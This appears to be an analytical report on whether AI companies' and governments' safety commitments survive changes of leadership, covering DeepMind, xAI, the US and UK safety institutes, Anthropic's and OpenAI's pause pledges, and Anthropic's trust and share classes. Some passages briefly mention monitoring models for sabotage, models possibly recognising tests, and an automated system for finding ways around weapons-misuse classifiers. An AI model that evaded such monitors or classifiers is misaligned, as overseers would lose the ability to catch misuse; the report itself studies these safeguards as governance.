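Larry Page was Google's chief executive when it bought DeepMind. Sundar Pichai, who succeeded him in 2015, may have felt less bound by what Page had agreed to. But Google had good reasons to keep control of DeepMind whoever was in charge. It had paid more than $500 million for the company and was still covering its losses during the talks, and AI was becoming more important to Google's main business. DeepMind's founders had the most bargaining power before the sale, when they could still refuse it.

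These terms weakened even though Hassabis, one of the founders who had wanted them, stayed in charge until August 2026. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that he would become the unit's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously its chief technology officer, now leads Google DeepMind and reports to Pichai. He told staff that the mission of building AI responsibly had not changed and that his main focus was the plan for Gemini, Google's family of AI models. The safety framework he inherited from Hassabis already promises less about pausing than it once did.

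### xAI before and after SpaceX

Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, whose directors must by law balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. The company had given up that status by May 2024, but few outsiders knew until CNBC reported it in August 2025. xAI also missed its own May 2025 deadline for a finished safety framework, which it published that August.

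SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, absorbed xAI in February 2026. In the Future of Life Institute's index, xAI fell from a D in winter 2025 to an F in summer 2026, and the later edition found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. The change of owner may not explain the lower grade, although it happened between the two editions. xAI had also failed for the first time to answer the institute's survey, which left the reviewers with less evidence, and it had dropped its legal status and missed its deadline long before the merger. Musk controlled xAI and could amend its promises both before and after the merger, though a researcher who counted changes of legal owner would record turnover.

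### What a new president changed

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their safety tests. Donald Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Biden could have done little to prevent this, because any president can cancel a predecessor's order by signing another. Among the AI cases, this is the clearest example of a promise that failed because the person who made it left office.

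Wang and colleagues note that the companies' commitments to the White House outlasted the order. The companies had said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force. The Biden administration had not set up a system for monitoring the commitments, so the next administration had no such system to dismantle.

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to study and test advanced models. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their models. Wang and colleagues gave only these two companies the point for sharing information with the government. The institute's director left in February 2025. In June the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and directed it towards national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological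 weapons. The center continued to test models with OpenAI and Anthropic.

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government created Britain's institute in November 2023, and Labour came to power eight months later. In February 2025 the new government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not work on bias or free speech. The institute kept testing models for dangerous abilities. In both countries the new government narrowed the institute's work to purposes it shared, which gives some support to the idea that successors keep what they can adapt to their own aims. However, both institutes depended on companies' cooperation for access, so neither had been much of an obstacle to anyone.

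The Trump administration later went further than its predecessor had. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its public release, citing national security, according to the Future of Life Institute. The department used export controls, which did not depend on the 2023 commitments. A change of government can remove pressure to keep a safety promise, but companies can't assume that the pressure won't return.

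### Promises dropped without a clear change of control

In June 2018, after thousands of employees protested against Google's work on drone footage for the Pentagon, Pichai published AI principles that listed applications Google would not pursue, including weapons. The pledge had some effect at first. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles.

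Google removed the list in February 2025. Pichai was still chief executive, and Hassabis, whose company had obtained a ban on military use in 2014, co-wrote the announcement, which cited global competition over AI and argued that democracies should lead. In April 2026 Google made a deal that lets the Pentagon use its technology. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that several employees said publicly that they had resigned over the deal. In this case the broken promise caused the turnover, which may also make the next promise easier to drop, because the employees who leave are probably the ones most willing to protest.

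Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also moved away from earlier bans on military uses, according to the Future of Life Institute. When several companies reverse similar policies within two years, a shared cause such as competition or government demand is more likely than a change of personnel at any one company.

OpenAI wrote its promise to keep AGI out of its commercial deals into a contract. When Microsoft first invested in the company in 2019, the terms excluded AGI from Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology. OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had reached AGI. The board, whose duty was to humanity, would thus keep the most powerful systems, whatever investors wanted.

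OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote these terms repeatedly. In 2023 they reportedly agreed to define AGI by the ability to generate about $100 billion in profits, which has little to do with how dangerous a system is. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent expert panel would have to confirm any declaration of AGI, and that Microsoft would have rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including models built after AGI. In April 2026 they made OpenAI's remaining payments to Microsoft independent of its technical progress, so that declaring AGI would have little financial effect.

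Altman led OpenAI and Satya Nadella led Microsoft throughout. Bargaining between the two companies is enough to explain the rewrites. Microsoft wanted to be sure of keeping what it had paid for, and OpenAI could trade the clause for Microsoft's consent to restructure and more freedom to use other cloud providers. Most of OpenAI's directors had changed after the crisis of November 2023, and the new ones may have valued the clause less.

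OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to change the contract, which in a sense entrenched the promise but gave it little protection. Microsoft wanted the clause gone, and OpenAI needed no other outsider's consent. In the Ben & Jerry's dispute, the claims that survived belonged to directors who wanted the promises kept, but nobody with that motive had a right to object when OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated.

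### The cases side by side

The table gives the time from each promise to the change that tested it. Where the same leaders stayed, that change is the rewrite of the promise. Like the fiscal episodes, these cases are mostly well-known failures, but they suggest that disruption can come early. In eight of the ten rows, the change came within two years.

| Promise | Change | Time between them | Outcome | Did turnover plausibly cause it? |
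|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: 20 percent of its computing power for alignment (July 2023) | The project's leaders resigned (May 2024) | 10 months | OpenAI disbanded the team and counted all safety work towards the promise | Partly, though shortages may have begun earlier |
| Inflection: the White House commitments (July 2023) | Its chief executive and most staff left for Microsoft (March 2024) | 8 months | It scored half the average of the other original signatories | Possibly, but its business changed too |
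| Google: an ethics board and no military use for DeepMind (January 2014) | Pichai replaced Page at Google (October 2015) | About 20 months | Talks on independence failed in 2021, and Google now supplies the Pentagon | Possibly, but Google's interests also changed |
| xAI: public-benefit status (March 2023) | xAI dropped it under Musk (by May 2024) | 14 months | The status was gone well before the SpaceX merger | No |
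| US government: reports on safety tests (October 2023) | Trump replaced Biden (January 2025) | Just under 15 months | Trump revoked the order | Yes |
| Original seven companies: the White House commitments (July 2023) | Trump replaced Biden (January 2025) | 18 months | The commitments stayed in place without monitoring | Unknown, because the scores stop at the end of 2024 |
| US government: an institute to test models (November 2023) | Trump replaced Biden (January 2025) | 14 months | It survived with a new name and narrower aims | Yes, for the narrower aims |
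| UK government: an institute to test models (November 2023) | Labour replaced the Conservatives (July 2024) | 8 months | It survived with a new name and narrower aims | Probably, for the narrower aims |
| Google: no AI for weapons (June 2018) | Google removed the pledge under Pichai (February 2025) | 6 years 8 months | Google made a deal with the Pentagon in April 2026 | No |
| OpenAI and Microsoft: no licence for AGI (July 2019) | They redefined AGI under the same chief executives (2023) | About 4 years | By April 2026, declaring AGI had little financial effect | Probably not, though OpenAI's board changed before the later rewrites |

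## Pause pledges at Anthropic and OpenAI when they came close to binding

Most of those promises took effect immediately. Anthropic and OpenAI also pledged to stop work on a model if it became too dangerous before the safeguards were ready, a condition that was far off when they made the pledge. In 2026 both companies came close enough to meeting that condition for outsiders to start seeing what they would do.

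### Anthropic's policy before the rewrite

The pause pledge of September 2023 had one narrow exception, for an extreme emergency. Anthropic widened this exception in the second version of its policy, in October 2024. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, quotes the new wording. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was "on track to imminently pass" one, without equivalent protections. In return, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and try seriously to persuade the US government to act.

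The 2024 exception was far easier to meet, because it required only a careless rival at about the same level of ability, and the leading companies are usually within months of each other. Anthropic also put it in a footnote, where it was easy to miss. The opening sentence of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, and did not mention rivals.

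By October 2024 Anthropic had also found parts of its first policy, from 2023, hard to follow. The policy relied on a sixfold margin to give early warning, but Anthropic disclosed that in one area of risk it had not designed its tests to establish that margin and could not predict it with confidence. Some tests had also left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as having it reason step by step. The company judged that none of this had created much danger.

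Anthropic's pause pledge faced its first real test in May 2025, when the company released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 safeguards, including separate models, called classifiers, that screen requests and answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. The safeguards were ready in time, so the company didn't have to pause. Eight days before the launch, though, it had amended a footnote on security. The level 3 standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a hostile state from the threats it covered. The amendment excluded all sophisticated insiders, and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic called this a minor revision, and it may have been, but it made the standard easier to meet just before the company had to comply.

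Anthropic did less well on another promise in its 2023 policy, to define level 4 before training a level 3 model. In February 2026, nine months after launching Opus 4, it still described its higher levels as largely undefined. By then it had set some danger thresholds beyond level 3 but left most of the matching safeguards vague, so the promise was at best half kept. Keeping it would not have required a pause or help from competitors.

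### What version 3.0 removed

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It added that ruling out this ability with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. If the model had crossed this threshold, Anthropic would have had to produce an "affirmative case", a written argument that it had identified and dealt with the main risks of a model pursuing its own aims.

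Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed both the threshold and the duty. It kept only a higher threshold for AI research, a doubling of the pace of progress. It also removed the language that had led readers to conclude that Anthropic would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable.

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing safeguards | Anthropic pauses training or release | No promise to pause |
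| Rivals with weaker safeguards | Anthropic starts high and may go lower | Anthropic starts lower and goes higher if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead |
| Security against theft by states | Anthropic requires it at a later threshold | Anthropic recommends it to the whole industry |
| Models that automate AI research | Anthropic makes an affirmative case | Anthropic pursues the goals in its roadmap |

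Some duties stayed unilateral, so Anthropic accepts them whatever its competitors do. It promises to keep protections at least as strong as level 3 against chemical and biological weapons, and to report on its models' capacity for sabotage and how it monitors them. A third party reviews each year whether the company has followed the policy's main procedures, and staff can report suspected violations anonymously. Williams and Freund call the unilateral commitments "relatively modest". The level 3 protections were already in place, so for the time being Anthropic only had to maintain them to keep that promise.

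Anthropic has also made a new promise to put significant effort into matching a rival's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they are better and could match them at comparable cost. This could raise standards, but it has no effect if all competitors' safeguards are equally poor.

The largest addition was the Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. It covers all the company's public models, and internal ones that could pose significant extra risk. Anthropic must explain why it thinks the benefits of going ahead justify the danger. If its reasoning rests partly on how little it adds to the risk others already create, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. The second full edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues through a series of graded claims, such as that severe misalignment the company has missed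 is "very unlikely" to pervade its models. It also lists ways Anthropic could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than the company believes.

Outsiders can read a Risk Report and challenge the company's argument for continuing. Under the old pledge, they would have seen either a pause or an excuse for not pausing. But a company can concede in a Risk Report that the danger is unacceptable, release the model the same day, and still comply with its policy.

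### The later versions and the roadmap

Anthropic revised the new policy four times in the next five months. Version 3.1, in April, defined the remaining threshold for AI research more clearly. It also stated that Anthropic could pause whenever it thought that was appropriate, even if the policy didn't require it. The company pointed out that this was already true. The statement doesn't commit Anthropic to pausing, so outsiders can't use it to hold the company to a pause.

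Version 3.2, later in April, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. This transferred control over information, but not over the decision to release a model. Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for helping with new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4, in July, kept the same overall structure.

The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that Anthropic describes as ambitious but achievable, and Anthropic grades its own progress. By April 2026 it had met two of them by starting several "moonshot" research projects on security and finishing an internal report on its data retention policies. It then replaced the first goal with more detailed goals for carrying out the projects.

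In February 2026, Anthropic set a harder goal of building an internal method that would find ways around its weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for such discoveries. It had only "moderate confidence" of succeeding by January 1, 2027. It built an automated system, compared its findings with those from bounties run between April and September, and declared the goal complete on October 6, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The newest goals include a policy framework on the pace of AI development, due by January 15, 2027 (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026)).

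So the non-binding goals have had a good first year. But a company is likely to keep promises like these, which are near-term, useful to its own engineers and less expensive than a pause. Many companies with climate targets met theirs too. The roadmap shows that Anthropic will do safety work it has announced, but gives little evidence about whether it would give up revenue.

### Whether the people or the incentives changed

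Co-founders Dario and Daniela Amodei were Anthropic's chief executive and president both when it made the pause pledge and when it removed the pledge. They still held those jobs in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for its stock market listing. The post of Responsible Scaling Officer passed from one co-founder, Sam McCandlish, to another, Jared Kaplan, in October 2024.

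Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, looks more like a successor, because he was working for a charitable funder when the company made the pledge and joined Anthropic only in 2025. But he had helped develop the idea of if-then commitments, and he is married to Daniela Amodei. His 2024 primer had already suggested a wide exception for competition, so anyone who hired him to rework the policy had a fair idea of what he thought.

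His arrival can't have started the retreat, because Anthropic widened its exception before he joined. He also couldn't have changed the policy alone, because the board had to approve it. At most, having a new drafter made it easier for the founders to change course, or made the change clearer.

The incentives fit Kydland and Prescott's account of time inconsistency quite well. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that many of the people Anthropic had recruited chose it because of some responsible practice it was known for. A pledge to pause may have been one such practice. Dropping the pledge could make those people leave and deter future recruits, but it could not undo past hiring.

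Anthropic, however, says it learned things between 2023 and 2026 that made the old rule a bad one, which would make the change a response to new evidence rather than time inconsistency. One way to test this is to ask which facts were new. The difficulty of measuring dangerous abilities probably was new, but the competition was less so. Anthropic recalls that in 2023 it already expected the later safeguards to be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve alone, and hoped that by then governments would see the danger and help. The pledge therefore depended on government help that Anthropic hoped for but did not write in as a condition.

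### The case for removing the pledge

Anthropic mainly argues that the public cares about the total risk from AI, whichever company creates it. If one careful developer stops and the rest carry on, the least careful set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that "this situation has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

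A commenter on the forum LessWrong put rough numbers on this argument. Suppose things go well 80 percent of the time if Anthropic moves fast, but only 60 percent of the time if a rival gets there first. Then stopping alone and letting a rival win is a bad bet. The numbers are guesses, but they are useful for finding where the argument gives out. Suppose a pause would raise Anthropic's own figure to 90 percent, and would cost it the lead with probability p. The pause is worth it if

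0.9 × (1 − p) + 0.6 × p > 0.8,

which is true whenever p is below one third. An open-ended pause might well carry a higher risk than that. A pause of a few weeks probably would not. So the argument is a good one against promising to stop for as long as it takes, and a poor one against ever stopping at all. It also assumes that Anthropic really is more careful than its rivals, something most of them presumably believe about themselves.

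The pledge may also have made Anthropic less honest. Testers have a reason to find that a model falls just short of a threshold if declaring it crossed would mean very expensive safeguards or a halt. Williams and Freund report this as one of the company's justifications. Governments close to their deficit limits had a similar motive to make optimistic forecasts.

Defenders of the change add that Anthropic wrote its first rules without knowing how its models, or the tests for danger, would develop. In September 2023 its models were essentially chat programs, while by 2026 they could use computers and work on their own for long stretches. The company had expected tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, but it found a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't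 show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, and the result was still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

This is a strong reason to change the thresholds but a weaker one to drop the duty to pause, which Anthropic could have tied to a better test or to the failure to make a convincing safety argument. The real obstacle was probably the security standard. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which judged that its own highest level of protection for model weights was "currently not possible" and would likely require help from national security agencies. A promise to pause until the company met such a standard might therefore have meant pausing permanently.

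Voluntary policies were also meant to try out practices that governments could later require. On this view, a practice can shape the law even if the company that pioneered it was free to drop it. California, New York and the European Union have since required developers to publish safety frameworks, and Anthropic gives its own policy some of the credit. However, none of those laws made the pause a requirement.

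### The case against

Critics say Anthropic's staff had told them the policy would bind the company against later temptation, as Odysseus had himself tied to the mast to resist the Sirens. In October 2023, for instance, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic safety researcher, publicly defended such policies as a better way to get a pause. People joined the company or spoke up for it on that understanding. If Anthropic had always regarded the pledge as provisional, they argue, it should have corrected them while it was benefiting from their support.

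Williams and Freund accept much of this. They write that Anthropic "gave the impression" that the commitment was binding, and failed to correct it. But they also note that the 2024 exception made every commitment in the policy conditional in principle. Karnofsky has described the old pause commitments as "implied", whereas others think they were stronger.

Whether Anthropic broke a promise depends on what people understood it to have promised. If it promised to follow whatever policy was in force, it kept its word when it adopted version 3.0, because it changed the rule through the proper procedure before the rule required a pause. If it promised not to train dangerous models without adequate safeguards, as it said in its own one-sentence description, it took the promise back. The second reading seems more natural for somebody deciding whether to take a job there. Few people assume that a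 company's headline promise lasts only until the company changes its mind, even when the company writes in the document that it will evolve.

The exception makes the rewrite look worse in one respect, because Anthropic already had a clause for the situation it feared. To use it, the company would have had to show that a rival was at or near the threshold without equivalent safeguards, admit how dangerous AI had become and campaign for regulation. Anthropic avoided these modest requirements for departing from the rule by removing the pledge before any rival had met the first condition.

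The most general objection is that a pledge its maker can amend at will commits it to nothing. This is close to true of the pause but goes too far as a description of the whole policy. Anthropic says the policy made the level 3 safeguards a requirement for launching models, which pushed the company to build them sooner. That is its own account, but the classifiers do exist. The policy seems to have influenced Anthropic when compliance was manageable, and to have given way when the company expected compliance to become very burdensome. Barro and Gordon's model predicts similar behavior when a promise rests on reputation alone.

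Some critics doubt that any of the replacements matter, because collecting and publishing information does not stop a company from training the next model. Williams and Freund were at first closer to this view and thought the change rather negative, mainly because it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. After studying it they became more positive, and concluded that it was "better to be honest about constraints" than to keep commitments nobody would follow. In their view, Anthropic could have kept the pledge and paused, or kept it and invoked the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small. They preferred a third option, which was to drop the pledge openly and explain why.

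Williams and Freund had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause, so they thought it gave up little in the rewrite. The change was mostly a gain in candour for anyone who shared that doubt, but anyone who had believed the pledge lost a protection and some trust. Williams and Freund also worried that Anthropic still sets its own goals and grades its own work. They suggested commitments it could easily have added, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals or a board vote before the release of very capable models.

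### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, allowed it to keep developing a model only if the model's risk was rated "high" or below once safeguards were in place. The April 2025 version has two levels of dangerous ability: "High", which requires safeguards before release, and "Critical", which also requires them during development. At the Critical level, OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

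A model is Critical for cyberattacks if, for example, it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI decides whether a model has reached that level and writes the standard that would let work resume. A halt could therefore be long or short, depending on how demanding that standard is.

The 2025 version also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge that it is making the change, and judge that the change adds little to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic had adopted an exception six months earlier out of the same worry about rivals, but it was looser because a rival only had to be on track to reach the threshold. OpenAI's clause came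 ten months before Anthropic dropped its pause, so it can't have been a reaction to that decision.

In August 2026 OpenAI reportedly paused a training run after giving a model a Critical rating for cyber abilities. If the 2025 wording was still in force, a written rule called for that pause, and this would be the closest case so far of a company keeping its pledge when a once-distant trigger was met. The strength of this evidence depends on how long the run stopped and whether OpenAI had settled on a Critical standard before restarting it. A pause of a few days for security checks would be a much easier test than one that let a competitor overtake.

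Altman led OpenAI both when it wrote the rule and when the rule applied. Even on the most favourable reading, then, the episode shows that leaders were willing to keep their own rule, but not whether their successors would be. It still suggests that companies do not always rewrite a burdensome rule as its trigger approaches, even though the history of Anthropic's policy might lead one to expect that they do.

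### Anthropic reaches its threshold

The current text gives a fairly exact definition of the AI research threshold that was kept in version 3.0. The threshold is met if Anthropic's models replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the company observes or expects AI progress at double its normal pace, with automation plausibly a substantial cause. The doubling applies to AI abilities, not researchers' productivity. If effective compute normally grew ninefold in a year, double the pace would mean 81-fold growth, or two years' progress in one.

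On November 2, 2026, Anthropic warned investors in a filing for its stock market listing that it might imminently meet this threshold. It also disclosed that it had previously failed to notice such an acceleration until after it had happened, and that it might rewrite the policy, according to Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026). Eight days later, it filed an amendment saying it had determined "that we have met this threshold", as quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before the amendment, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain.

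So the trigger arrived less than nine months after Anthropic removed the pause. Version 2.2 would have required at least enough security to stop a state from stealing the weights of a model that could speed up progress this much. Without that security, the company would have had to stop or invoke its exception. The old rule applied to models that had reached the threshold, so a forecast might not have triggered it in November, though it would at least have been very close.

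Under the current policy, Anthropic's own plan at this point is to pursue ambitious security projects, log and analyse all its critical AI development, test its models' alignment and the safeguards against misuse, and publish the findings for outside review. Its recommendations to the industry go further and include controls that not even a chief executive could bypass, which would help protect against a careless successor. Anthropic does not commit to adopting these recommendations unless others do.

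The declaration gives some support to the argument about honesty. Anthropic no longer had a duty to pause when it announced that it had met its most serious threshold, and it did so before any single model clearly had. But it was about to sell shares, and had its own reasons both to disclose a risk and to advertise rapid progress. Nobody can know what it would have declared under version 2.2.

### The pauses of November 2026

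On November 30, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced several delays, including one of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining the company's next model. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage about this delay, which gives its purpose as better security for the model's weights and better alignment.

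Separately, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the classifiers that catch misuse, and had limited its own employees' use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. Some press coverage conflated these measures. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports a six-week delay to a release, but the passage it quotes makes general release depend on the classifiers and gives no date.

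No written rule appears to have required any of this. Amodei wrote that the company had "recently decided" on the higher standard for training, and that no incident or credible fear of one had prompted the delay. The company's plan for the research threshold doesn't call for a halt. Under the policy, Anthropic does promise to go beyond that plan if it has a clear lead, but Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The release pause comes closer to an existing rule, because Anthropic must keep its weapons classifiers at least as robust as its first ones. But Amodei justified the pause by what more capable models need, which is a higher bar.

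The company thus chose to do for six weeks roughly what its abandoned pledge would have required for as long as necessary. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a short pause can be worth the risk when an open-ended one is not. If Anthropic's lead was three months, six weeks would use up half of it, which may have been a considerable loss.

Investors did not seem to think so. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's price is poor evidence, particularly as rumours that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption had spread over the weekend. But if investors didn't mind the delay, it was an easier test than a pause that threatened the company's revenue would have been.

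Outsiders also had trouble telling whether the delay was real. One reader on LessWrong asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would spend the six weeks on later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that after such a public statement, somebody inside would expose a sham. Outside evaluators from METR and two other organisations may be a better safeguard, because Anthropic has given them what it calls "employee-like access" and they could in principle see whether the run had stopped.

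Some of the other measures required sacrifices that are harder to fake. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than a hundred others, including senior leaders. This partly meets the staffing commitment Williams and Freund had wanted, but a transfer is easier to reverse than a published minimum. The company would also try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to help train its successors. For the whole industry, Amodei proposed a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could be used this way. Mowshowitz (2026), a critic of the company's strategy, allowed in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, and at other times doesn't.

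In an essay on his personal website, Amodei wrote that the training delay could last longer if he was not satisfied with progress by January, and that Anthropic would stop altogether if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. A new chief executive would have no duty to act on either statement.

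## Trusts, share classes and charters meant to outlast founders

Shortly before its shares began trading, Anthropic rewrote the rules on who can replace Amodei as chief executive. Whether it ever gets a chief executive who disagrees with him depends on who holds that power. Anthropic and OpenAI have each given the power to choose directors to a guardian, a body meant to put the mission ahead of profit. Outsiders can read the legal documents behind these arrangements to see who could drop a safety promise and how.

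### Anthropic's five kinds of shares

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, sets out five classes of shares. The company kept them in its amendment of November 17.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing four of the seven directors | No |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1 percent of the vote, including the other three directors | No |
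| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General matters, with the remaining 49.9 percent | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

The founders' single Class F share gives them far more voting power than their ownership alone would. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, together about a tenth of the company. The founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their stakes. If they do, they will own about 2 percent of Anthropic and still have 50.1 percent of the general vote.

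The trust, by contrast, acts through the board, which appoints the chief executive and approves the safety policy. On paper, the trust could elect four of the seven directors, who could then replace Amodei or restore the pause pledge, and the founders could not use the general vote to stop it. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, notes that one of those four seats needs an additional approval. Depending on who gives that approval, the trust may control only three seats on its own.

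A guardian also has to use its power. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, a director chosen by the trust resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not filled the seat by October 7. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive breaking ties. So for about five months, the trust was entitled to a board majority but did not have one.

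### When founders leave

According to Reuters' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a founder who quits, dies, sells too many shares or is removed for "cause" leaves the group that controls the Class F share. The remaining founders keep the full 50.1 percent of the votes and decide by majority how to cast them. If they can't reach a majority, the share's votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes, so public shareholders decide the outcome.

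Controlling the share requires four founders when seven or six remain, three when five or four remain, and two when three remain. Those two could then decide any general vote at one of the world's most valuable companies, even if the third founder and every other shareholder opposed them.

According to Lichtenberg, the Class F share disappears if fewer than three founders remain for 90 days. Class A holders would then elect three directors by themselves, and the trust, whose share has no expiry date, would still elect four. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust would run the company from then on. A buyer of every Class A share would still get only three seats, which is much better protection than Cadbury's workers or WhatsApp's users had.

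The company's voting shareholders could also change. Zinner puts Amazon's stake at 14.6 percent and Google's at 13.4 percent. Neither stake has a general vote today, but Class N shares generally become Class A shares when their holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Such sales could give the votes attached to more than a quarter of the company to investors nobody can identify now.

If the seven founders left at the rate of chief executives of large companies, 12 percent a year, the chance that fewer than three would remain after ten years would be about 70 percent. But at that rate there was only about a 1 percent chance that all seven would stay for the company's first five years, as they did. A rate of 5 percent a year seems more realistic, and it lowers the chance that fewer than three would remain after ten years to about 10 percent. Both calculations assume that the founders leave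 independently of one another, which is doubtful because they all quit OpenAI in 2020 to start the company together.

Accounts of the rule also differ on whether the co-founders' successors count. Reuters, which saw a copy of the filing in September, reported that the share begins to lose its power when two or fewer "co-founders or their successors" remain. Lichtenberg, writing after the October filing, counts only the original seven. If successors count, control could pass to people who made none of Anthropic's promises, and it might never reach the trust.

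### When shareholders want the trust removed

Public shareholders can't remove the trust by themselves, because even together they would have less than half of the general vote. Under the charter in force before the listing, turning the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of shareholders.

The original design let stockholders override the trustees. In the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), lawyers who worked on the trust explained that an override required a supermajority, which would grow as the company's technology became more powerful. They called the trust "a kind of modest experiment", which is a fair reason to include an override. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a machine-written reference page, gives one threshold as 85 percent of the voting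 power, but this figure predates the listing and may no longer apply.

It matters a lot whether the founders' special share would count towards such a threshold. If it did, the founders could block the trust's removal, since everyone else combined could reach only 49.9 percent. They could not remove it alone, because they would need another 34.9 points, or the votes of about 70 percent of Class A shares.

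The listing seems to have created another way to overrule the trust. Mowshowitz read the filing closely and concluded that the founders can do so if the employees join them. Before the filing became public, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had described the employees' shares as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. The protection therefore depends on the employees, and on how large a majority of them the founders need.

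Investors who only want higher profits have little chance of overriding this arrangement. It is weaker against the founders, whom a guardian most needs to be able to restrain if time inconsistency is the danger. McCallum's complaint about central banks applies here, because part of the commitment problem has moved from the company's policy to the rules about who can overrule the trust. Those rules can also change. In September 2026 the founders were still asking shareholders to approve the special share, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

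### The trustees and the safety policy

The trust has five seats. Zinner reports that the sitting trustees choose new trustees by majority vote, after notifying a committee of the company's board, and that they serve one-year terms they can renew without limit. Because the trustees pick their own successors, a hostile chief executive or buyer can't wait for vacancies and fill them, as a president can at the Federal Reserve.

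However, self-selection does not keep the same people in place. Of the five trustees Anthropic named in September 2023, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, remained by October 2026. Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on AI alignment, left for the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, had joined, but he had left by late October. The other trustees then were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, who joined in June; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined in October. All seven founders are still at the company, so the trustees have so far turned over much faster than the founders they are meant to outlast.

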